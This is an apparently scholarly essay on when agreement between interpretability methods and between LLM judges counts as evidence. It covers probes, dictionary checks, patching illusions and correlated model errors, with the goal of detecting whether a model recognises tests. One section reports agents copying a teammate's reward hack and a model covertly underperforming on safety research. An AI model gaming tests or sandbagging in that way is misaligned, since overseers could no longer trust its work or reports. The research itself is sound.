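Which experiment to run next depends on what else could explain the results so far. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, bases an account of agreement on this idea. A second method adds support if it would probably have given a different result had some rival explanation of the first result been true. On this account, it doesn't matter how different the two methods are in other respects.

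### Pollen, dust and a piece of the Sphinx

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown looked at pollen in water through a microscope and saw that the grains kept jittering. The grains were unusually large and cylindrical, so their shape might have caused the motion. Brown tried pollen from other plants, and it moved too. The cause might also have been a vital force in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also moved. Later physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the time Perrin argued that invisible movements within the liquid caused the jittering, these experiments had ruled out most of the other explanations.

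Brown's experiments were far from independent, since a fault in how he suspended the particles could have affected pollen and minerals alike. Conditional independence fails as well, because if Perrin was wrong and a vital force moves the grains, seeing one kind of pollen move makes it more likely that the next kind will. Schupbach concludes that the experiments weren't persuasive because of independence. The minerals mattered because Perrin's explanation predicted that they would move, while the vital force hypothesis predicted that they wouldn't.

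Schupbach gives five conditions for a new method to add support in this way:

- Researchers have already obtained the result in at least one way.
- The favoured explanation accounts for what they found, and so does a rival.
- The two explanations compete.
- The favoured explanation strongly predicts that the new method will give the same result, and the rival strongly predicts that it won't.
- The new method gives the same result.

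Two explanations can be rivals even if both could be true. For example, a model might represent that it is being tested, while a probe meant to detect this responds only to formal wording. If the wording fully explains the probe's score, the score no longer supports the claim that the model represents being tested.

If a probe's test prompts are all formal, even a very different method, such as circuit search, would probably agree with it on those prompts, whether or not formality caused the probe's results. Running the same probe on chatty test prompts and formal business letters is hardly a new method, but it could show that formality was the cause.

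### How much a beaten rival is worth

Let $H$ be the favoured explanation, $H'$ a rival that can't be true at the same time, and $C$ everything else that might be true. $E$ stands for the results so far and $R$ for the new one. If $H$ makes $R$ almost certain and $H'$ makes it almost impossible, Schupbach's formula reduces to

$$P(H \mid E, R) \approx \frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(H \mid E) + P(C \mid E)\,P(R \mid C, E)}$$

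Suppose that after two methods agree, a researcher gives the claim a probability of 50%, the formality explanation 30%, and everything else 20%. A new method then produces a result that excludes formality but that the claim and all the other explanations predicted. The claim's probability rises to 0.5/0.7, or 71%. If formality had also predicted the result, the claim's probability would have stayed at 50%, however unusual the method. Excluding a rival with a probability of 1% would have raised it to only 50.5%.

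This is consistent with the earlier formula for correlated methods. The new result has a probability of 1 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, so it multiplies the odds by 2.5. Schupbach's advice is, in effect, to reduce the second probability by choosing a method that would disagree with the first if the most likely rival explanation were true. Agreement between two such methods can be stronger evidence than agreement between independent ones, because the second method tends to be right where the first is wrong.

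Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that the account fits Brown's experiments but adds that the favoured explanation has to include the claim that the methods work. A person's weight explains the number on a bathroom scale only if the scale is working. Similarly, a model's awareness of a test explains a high probe score only if the probe responds to that awareness. Harris argues that this requirement makes the account inapplicable to many groups of scientific models, because their assumptions about the world contradict each other. Interpretability methods could have the same problem when one treats a concept as a single direction and another treats it as something more complicated.

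### Stronger evidence and safer claims

A second method can be useful even if it doesn't make the evidence stronger. In *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, Staley (2004) distinguishes how strongly data support a hypothesis (strength) from how well the claim to have that evidence would survive if one of its assumptions turned out to be false (security). A second result can make the claim more secure by supporting an assumption behind the first result, or by serving as a back-up if that assumption fails.

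In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, the probe and the explainer each had a likelihood ratio of 6. A researcher who multiplies them and reports 36 needs the assumptions behind both methods to be true. One who reports only 6, and notes that either method supports it, can still be right if one method's assumptions are false. Staley points out that a scientist has to choose between these two uses of the results, since combining them into a stronger claim creates more ways to be wrong about its strength.

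Agreement between methods doesn't always make a claim more secure. Two particle detectors built on different physical principles will often agree even if one of them gives a signal half the time when no particle is there. Their agreement is then not evidence of a particle. Staley therefore asks for discriminant validation, a check that the methods stop agreeing when what they are supposed to detect is absent.

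Physicists did this in 1994, when the CDF collaboration at Fermilab published evidence for the top quark. One of its searches looked for particle tracks that began slightly away from the point of collision, a sign that a bottom quark had travelled a short distance and decayed. The program for this search picked out six events. Two other programs analysed the same detector's data in different ways, and at least one of them also picked out five of the six.

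The team had measured how often the programs made the same mistakes. In a control sample, at least one of the other programs repeated about 20% of the first program's mistakes. At that rate, if all six events had been mistakes, about one would have been shared, and the chance of sharing five or more would have been about one in 600, assuming the mistakes were independent from one event to the next. In simulated top-quark decays, the programs overlapped on about 75% of events, which makes an overlap on five or more of the six slightly more likely than not. CDF used the agreement to support the first program and left the other two out of its main statistical estimate.

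### Rivals to the testing claim

Suppose an explainer model describes an activation as "this looks like a safety test", and a probe gives the same prompt a high score. The two results could agree for several reasons, though people might conclude that the target model represents that it is being tested and that this representation affects its answer.

| Rival explanation | Check | Result if the claim is true | Result if the rival is true |
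|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is in the prompt, and so in the activations, but the model doesn't use it | Remove or replace the concept in the activations | The answer changes as predicted | The answer stays the same |
| The label would fit any network | Repeat the labelling with a random dictionary or an untrained network | Scores fall sharply | Scores stay about the same |
| The probe learned the task itself | Train the same kind of probe on random labels | It does badly | It does nearly as well |
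| The intervention created the effect | Remove the part of the edit that later layers can't read | Most of the effect remains | Most of the effect disappears |
| Both methods respond to wording | Reword the prompt but keep its meaning | Both results stay the same | At least one result changes |

Under most of these rival explanations, a second probe trained in the same way would probably still match the first, so the match would exclude very little. If a second explainer model agreed with the first, another rival explanation would be that both learned the same habits from the same texts.

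A check can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the explanation is right. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a dictionary feature stays active when somebody paraphrases the text. In GPT-2, common features nearly always stayed active, while rare features did so 65% of the time in a small dictionary and 58.5% in a larger one. The cause was mostly a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. Rare features tend to be close to the cut-off, so a slight change in activation can push them below it.

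A "test" feature that disappears when someone rewords the prompt may therefore have been tracking meaning. Some rare features do track wording, so the 58.5% is an average over both kinds. But the check satisfies Schupbach's fourth condition only if a feature that tracks meaning would almost certainly survive the rewording, and nobody can assume that for rare features.

### Probes trained on random labels

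A probe is itself a small learning program, so it might do well because it learned the task from its training examples, regardless of what the target model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on activations from the language model ELMo to identify each word's part of speech from 45 categories. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random category and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising each word's category.

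| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random categories | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one is nearly as accurate when the labels are assigned at random. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but once the control was taken into account, their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

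The check wrongly assumes that success on the control task depends only on the probe. To memorise a category for each word, the probe also has to get the word's identity from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.5% on random categories, which would have made it the least selective in the comparison, although a different test in the same study suggested the opposite.

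Researchers now design controls to test particular rival explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early a state came. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success but removed any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

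A good control for the testing claim would give each benchmark a random label, shared by all its prompts. If a probe trained on these labels did well on new prompts from the same benchmarks, it would be recognising the benchmarks, which it could do without any information about whether the model recognises them as tests.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Feature labels need a similar check. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and prevented some of them from learning properly. A dictionary has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions. One baseline kept the directions at their random starting values. Another kept the encoder's weights at their random starting values and learned only each feature's threshold and direction.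 A "soft-frozen" version let the directions move only while their cosine similarity to their random starting values stayed at 0.8 or above.

The soft-frozen dictionaries did almost as well as the fully trained ones. Language models given a feature's label predicted when the feature would be active with an accuracy of 0.87, against 0.90 for full training. The best single feature for a concept identified it with an accuracy of 0.69, against 0.72. On a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing what language Parisians speak, the soft-frozen dictionaries scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

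These results are less damaging than they look, because a soft-frozen direction isn't very random. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and 0.6 to something it has learned. The stricter baselines did worse on several tests. With completely fixed directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7. The fixed encoder is probably the fairest baseline for testing labels, since a label describes when a feature is active and the encoder controls that.

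However, fixed random directions and full training both scored 0.70 on the single-feature test in at least one setting. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. Searching a large dictionary and finding a feature that agrees with a probe is therefore weak evidence, unless a random dictionary of the same size contains no feature that agrees as well.

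In an artificial setting with 3,200 known features, three of the four types of dictionary tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. The paper presents these results as a criticism of the tests, not as a rejection of dictionaries.

A random dictionary is still applied to the activations of a trained network, which contain plenty of information. Researchers must also randomise the network to find out whether a label depends on anything it learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that dictionaries for untrained and trained networks received similar average scores in several settings. Those scores can't exclude the rival explanation that the label would fit any network.

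### Present in the activations but unused

Like the witnesses to Hudson's trick plate, a probe and an explainer could both correctly report traces of the word "exam" that the model never uses. More methods that only read activations wouldn't show whether the model uses those traces. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this point in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Observations of natural activations don't generally determine what an edit will do, because two computations could give the same output for every naturally occurring activation and still respond differently to an edited one.

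In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method had ranked the dictionary features most associated with the task. Removing the top feature hardly changed the probability, but removing the 23rd raised it to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their main results, but those results show a similar pattern. Across four model-dictionary pairs, gradients correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of the cases where removal had an effect, while linear probes did so in 17% to 35%. The probes probably scored so low because they read only the last position, and so predict no change when a feature is active only at earlier ones.

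An edit that leaves the model's output unchanged doesn't prove that the model ignores a concept, because another component may take over or the same information may lie along several directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether the model needs the information. Training a new probe after the removal would show whether the information is still there.

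### How a patch can make its own route

An edit that works can also mislead people. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using a tiny network. The network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden numbers $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs the third plus twice the second, which equals $x$. The first hidden number is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, because changing it would change the output but it is always 0. The third passes $x$ to the output.

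Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activity from a run with input 5. Patching only the third number changes the output to 5. The researcher could instead patch along a direction that mixes the first two numbers equally. The hidden numbers then change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This second patch uses the difference between the inputs in the disconnected number to change the dormant one, so it produces the same output without changing the number that normally carries the signal.

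Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the task of identifying which of two named people receives something. They searched one block of the network for a single direction that would make the model switch names when patched. The block computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so changes along at least three quarters of its directions have no effect on later layers.

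| What they patched | Reduction in the model's preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The direction they found in the block | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The whole block | −8% |
| A direction in the main stream of activations | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Patching the whole block slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name, so the block probably doesn't normally carry this information. Removing the disconnected part of the first direction also eliminated most of that direction's effect. The direction in the main stream passed the same check easily.

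In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that sensible explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, and that the real examples result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection has some merit, since Makelov and colleagues accept that which direction counts as dormant in the tiny network depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. The GPT-2 evidence is better because it includes the whole block. The block could still carry the information along two directions whose effects normally cancel, though Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely.

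The danger is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the biggest effect, because that search can find dormant directions. The probe that Heidari and colleagues used for steering is less exposed to this danger because its direction came from average differences between prompts, and a dormant direction hardly varies between prompts. Strong enough steering could still move the activations outside their normal range.

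### Rivals that nobody has thought of

One objection is that researchers can only exclude the rivals they have listed. The biologists who studied group selection didn't list the assumptions that misled them. In Schupbach's formula, unlisted rivals belong to $C$. In the earlier example, if $C$ starts with a probability of 20% and always predicts the same results as the claim, the claim's probability cannot rise above 71%, however many listed rivals researchers exclude.

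One reply is that general diversity of methods is still useful. Staley notes that experimenters worry about assumptions they haven't thought to test, and that a similar result from a procedure with different assumptions offers some protection. This protection covers any assumption the two procedures don't share, even one nobody has listed. So even someone who accepts Schupbach's account of the known rivals has a good reason to care about independence of means.

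Discriminant validation goes further, because it can reveal a shared source of error before anyone has identified it. In another of Staley's examples, two detectors sit behind the same shielding, and some unknown background radiation gets through. If the physicists prevent the particles they are looking for from arriving, the detectors will still give matching signals, and the physicists will know that something is wrong.

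Interpretability researchers could do the same with prompts that they know the target model doesn't recognise as tests, perhaps using a model with planted answers. If a probe and an explainer never both flag the same prompt in a set of 100, their true rate of false agreement is probably below 3%. If they also jointly flag half of the genuine cases, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of at least about 17, whatever causes their mistakes. The prompts have to be hard negatives, though, because 100 casual conversations wouldn't reveal an unknown rival that depends on some feature of exam-like wording.

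## Do language models from different developers make different mistakes?

Researchers can easily get a second opinion on a machine explanation by showing the same evidence to another company's model. Suppose GPT, Claude and Gemini all describe an activation as a sign that the target model recognises a test. If language models tend to make the same mistakes regardless of developer, this agreement should count for less. The models' errors would not be independent, so it would be no great coincidence for all three to give the same wrong description. Testing each model separately would not reveal that they share errors, and nobody would have ruled out that language models just tend to say this. The main studies of shared mistakes use exam questions and similar tasks, whose known answers let researchers identify wrong responses.

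### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses results from two public leaderboards, each of which compares many models on the same set of multiple-choice questions. The AI company Hugging Face tested 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's Helm leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. This leaves out the questions both got right, on which any two good models agree.

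When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 42.3% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have matched 12.7% and 33.3% of the time. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, matched on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

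Kim and colleagues then estimated how much different characteristics contribute. The last row of this table is the sum of their separate estimates for the two models' accuracy.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, with average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Sizes further apart by one standard deviation | −2.2 points | no data |
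| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

Getting the second opinion from a different developer's model removes only a small part of the agreement. The figure for architecture may also include the effect of shared weights, because many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are released models that someone trained further.

The effect of accuracy is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and more accurate models may choose those more often. Mistakes in the answer key would also make errors look more alike, because two models that both gave the correct answer would be counted as sharing an error. More accurate models also make fewer mistakes, so they can share wrong answers on fewer questions even if their mistakes match more often. If two models are both wrong on 20% of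 questions and match on half of those, they share a wrong answer on 10% of all questions. If improvements cut the 20% to 5% but raise the matching to three quarters, they share one on less than 4%. Checking one model against the other would then produce less false agreement overall, but it would expose a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

Some studies report even higher correlations. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and the models' deviations from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 with one another. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. These figures overstate how much the models have in common, because both calculations subtract the same human rating or outcome from each model's answer. Two forecasters who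 said 50% every time would have an error correlation of 1 without sharing any bias about particular events.

### The same trend with a different measure

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

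Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree on about 81.3% of questions, nearly always because both were right. If they actually agree on 90%, $\kappa$ is 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

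Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and on one of their two benchmarks it did so in all 14 subjects.

They also found that language models give higher marks to models that resemble them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was the more accurate of the two on the multiple-choice version of the questions. The preference extended beyond relatives, and for all nine judges, similarity still predicted the mark after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In interpretability, language models often score machine explanations as well as write them, so a scorer that resembles the explainer may rate its explanations too highly.

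### Nine judges and two effective votes

If two models are both wrong about a yes-or-no claim, they must have given the same answer, so it matters how often they are wrong about the same claims. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. "A woman is walking her dog in the rain" implies "A woman is outdoors" but leaves open whether she is wearing boots. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the most common label as the correct answer. The judges were wrong between 28% and 36% of the time. Kohli marked each judge as right or wrong on every sentence pair and found that these marks had an average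 correlation of 0.391 across the 36 pairs of judges.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of votes. If $k$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair has correlation $\bar\phi$, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\big(1 + (k-1)\bar\phi\big)$$

For $n$ independent judges, it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as the panel's:

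$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

The formula treats all pairs as equally correlated, but a method without that assumption gave almost the same result, 2.16.

Adding more judges hardly helps, because it averages out only the mistakes that are peculiar to each judge. As $k$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\bar\phi$.

| Judges | Effective votes at a correlation of 0.391 | Effective votes at a correlation of 0.2 |
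|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.78 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.46 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 4.81 |
| No limit | 2.56 | 5 |

Three judges with a correlation of 0.2 are worth almost as much as nine with a correlation of 0.391.

The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When Kohli simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent mistakes, their majority was right about 94% of the time. On three other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although identifying that judge required knowing the correct answers.

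All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, making 29 mistakes. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been right at least 99.98% of the time, which would have meant no mistakes in a sample this size. Someone who assumed independence would therefore have expected an error rate hundreds of times too low. Unanimity was still useful, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items that divided the panel.

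Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen the official answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain the main result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

### How much a careful choice of models helps

In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different families. That comparison is weak because there were only two same-family pairs. But the three highest correlations were all between families: Claude with Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59) and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.56). The lowest that Kohli names, Gemini with Llama 4 Scout (0.16), was also between families. Knowing that two models come from different companies therefore doesn't help much in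 predicting how alike their mistakes are.

Later studies mostly confirm this. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 newer models from nine providers on a mixture of benchmarks and found average correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. On a harder one, the averages were 0.40 within families and 0.38 between them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a larger difference in correlation when they read models' activations, but this difference hardly affected how often two models accepted the same false claim.

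Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often a whole panel fails together. Suppose three models answer four questions. All three miss the first, and a different model misses each of the other three. Every model misses two of the four questions, and every pair misses one together, so the errors of any two models are uncorrelated. Now suppose that no model misses the first question and a different pair misses each of the others. The error rates and correlations are the same, but the three models never fail together.

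In a larger test with 67 models from 21 providers, all the models failed on the same 5.2% of questions in a mathematics benchmark. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 17 questions, but it suggests that a panel's average correlation can understate the risk of a unanimous mistake.

Tieman and Markou (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure*. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how well two models' answers compress together. Texts that share patterns compress better as a pair than separately. After removing the effects of length and character frequency, they found that models whose answers had less in common also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks they tried. The relationship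 was modest (average rank correlation of −0.22 after controls). Measuring how much the answers differed in meaning did not improve the prediction.

Tieman and Markou used this measure to choose diverse panels of five models. By majority vote, these panels gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other equally capable panels. The improvement is small, but the measure needs no answer key, so people could use it to choose explainer models, and it would be a better guide than the developer's name.

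### What makes the mistakes similar

If some items are hard for every model, models will tend to fail on the same ones even if they have nothing else in common. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar extent, which preserved the effect of difficulty but removed the other links between judges. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Goel and colleagues defined hard questions as those that few models answered correctly, and found only slightly more similarity on the hardest ones. Difficulty in either sense therefore explains little of the similarity between models. Some items might be easy for people but hard for language models, but that would itself be a shared weakness.

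Similar tuning seems to matter more. Developers tune a base model, which has learned only to continue text, by training it to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues compared pairs of models before and after this stage. One of the models, Falcon3 Mamba, doesn't use the transformer design of nearly all other language models.

| Pair | Similarity of base models ($\kappa$) | Similarity after instruction tuning ($\kappa$) |
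|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |

Similarity increased after tuning in every row. Goel and colleagues suggest this is because developers used similar instruction data, which is plausible but untested. They also conclude that architecture may matter less than data and tuning. The base model results support this, since the two Falcon models were the most alike despite their different designs. The tuned model results support it less, since the most similar pair was the two transformers, which came from different developers. The comparison included only one Mamba model, which is too few to tell how much architecture matters.

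*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared the mistakes language models make when sorting documents into categories. RoBERTa, an older type of model, shared fewer mistakes with newer text-generating models than those models shared with each other. The paper attributes this to RoBERTa learning each category from the labelled examples in its training data, while the newer models rely more on prior assumptions. But RoBERTa also has a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't separate the two possible causes.

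Overlapping training text is probably the most popular explanation for shared mistakes and the hardest to test. Spiro lists it alongside similar tuning and similar architecture, and says separating the three was beyond the study. One result points towards text. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters and the models were most biased on roughly the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. Models could have learned these biases from what people wrote. However, the comparison covered only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared for questions resolved later. A proper test would train otherwise identical models on separate bodies of text and count the mistakes they share.

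The format of a test can also create shared errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which stayed with the letters when Ali reordered the options. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Letter preference can't explain Kohli's result, because Kohli's judges answered in words and reordering the labels made almost no difference.

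These studies therefore rule out difficulty and answer order as main causes, at least for Kohli's panel, but they cannot show how much of the rest comes from text, tuning or architecture. Someone choosing explainer models thus has no single factor to vary that would reliably make the errors independent.

### Copying and shared reluctance

The models in these studies answered separately, and working together can remove whatever independence models have. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems whose faulty test could be passed only by breaking the rules. In one experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test every time. Copying a cheat is different from copying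 a mistaken explanation, but the result is a good reason to keep explainer models from reading each other's drafts if people intend to count their agreement as evidence.

Models could also fail together because they are unwilling to do the work. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks described as safety research, and about 16% when the same kind of work was described as capabilities research. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse. Finding out whether a model recognises tests is also safety research, so if several explainers had a similar disposition, they might all return bland descriptions that mention no test. People could mistake this for agreement that there was nothing to find. Not every model has this disposition, as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6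 Sol showed essentially no gap between the two kinds of task.

### From exam questions to explanations of networks

None of these tasks involves explaining part of a neural network, so the correlation of 0.391 between judges of sentence pairs does not measure the correlation between explainers.

Explainers' mistakes might be less correlated than models' mistakes on exams. Many exam mistakes come from false or missing beliefs about the world, which models could have learned from the same texts, whereas an explainer receives its evidence in the prompt and mostly has to find what some snippets have in common. But Kohli's judges also had both sentences in the prompt, and they still made similar mistakes. When Kohli asked them to reason step by step, the average correlation rose to 0.456.

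A better reason is that explanations can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. Chen found that joint failure became more common when models had to answer science questions without a list of options, with every model wrong on the same 12.7% of them. This is less worrying than it sounds, because in a large panel some model usually guesses a multiple-choice answer correctly, while models that all fail on an open question may give different wrong answers and so disagree. If two explainers independently wrote the same detailed and unusual description, chance would be a poor explanation for the match, as it was for Hacking's dots.

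Explanations are often vague, though, and people usually reduce them to a verdict such as "mentions a test" before comparing them. The comparison is then yes-or-no again, and every shared mistake counts as agreement. The evidence is also often ambiguous, so an explainer's prior assumptions may decide its answer. Kohli's judges shared a tendency to see contradictions where there were none, which was the main error on 26 of the 51 items they all got wrong. A panel of explainers that shared a tendency to see safety tests in strange, high-stakes conversations would similarly agree on wrong explanations.

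It seems sensible to assume that yes-or-no verdicts from different developers' explainers are about as correlated as Kohli's until somebody measures them. On that assumption, the earlier example with a correlation of 0.4 is more realistic than the one with independent explainers. The 0.4 example requires the correlation to hold separately among true claims and among false ones. Kohli's figures support something similar, since the average correlation was between about 0.34 and 0.48 within each of the three correct labels.

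Researchers could fairly easily measure whether models from different developers make different mistakes, rather than assume it. In *Pando*, the study with planted decision rules, GPT-5.1 proposed every rule. Researchers could give the same samples and tool outputs to models from several developers and count how often they name the same wrong fact. They could then repeat the test with different samples for each model, which would show how much of the shared error comes from the evidence and how much from the models.

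## Does reading activations instead of answers give an independent check?

Two language models can write the same wrong answer for different internal reasons, so reading their activations might give a more independent check than comparing their answers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with claims about the world, such as "Fifty-one is larger than fifty-two", because researchers know which of them are true. Their probes detect whether a model treats a claim as true. The probes don't explain how a network works, but they can share mistakes just as explanations can.

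The study covered 15 models with downloadable weights, from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J) and with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets. Geometry of Truth contains short factual statements, and TruthfulQA pairs questions with right and wrong answers. The RTE claims are that one text implies another, the BoolQ claims are that a passage answers a question with yes or no, and the IMDB claims are that a film review is positive or negative.

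After each claim, the researchers added "Is this claim true?" and read the model's verdict in two ways. One was the probability the model gave to answering "Yes". The other was a probe on the difference between its final-layer activations when the text ended in "Yes" and when it ended in "No". They tried both a mass-mean probe, which uses the direction from the average false claim to the average true one, and a logistic probe, which uses the boundary that best separates labelled examples. Each way of getting a verdict is called a reader, and a reader accepts a claim when its score is above a cut-off.

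### What determines false agreement

False agreement occurs when two readers both accept the same false claim. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each reader accepts, and $\rho$ the correlation between these errors. The rate of false agreement is then

$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. This is the earlier formula for correlated explainers, extended to readers with different error rates. The error rates also set limits:

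$$\max(0,\ p_1+p_2-1) \le FA \le \min(p_1,p_2)$$

Two readers can't share more mistakes than the more accurate one makes, and they must share some if their error rates add up to more than 100%.

Suppose one reader accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, they both accept 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.3, the second term adds $0.3 \times 0.300 \times 0.218$, or about 2 percentage points, which makes false agreement about 2.5%. It can't exceed 5%, which happens when the weaker reader repeats every mistake of the better one. (The correlation is then 0.69, the highest these error rates allow.)

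The likelihood ratio for a joint acceptance is the rate at which both readers accept true claims divided by the rate at which both accept false ones. If they jointly accept 80% of true claims, the ratio is 160 when their errors are independent, about 32 when their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and 16 when false agreement is at its upper limit. Even if we knew each reader's accuracy exactly, we would still have a tenfold uncertainty about how strongly their agreement supports a claim.

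### More accurate, but no more independent

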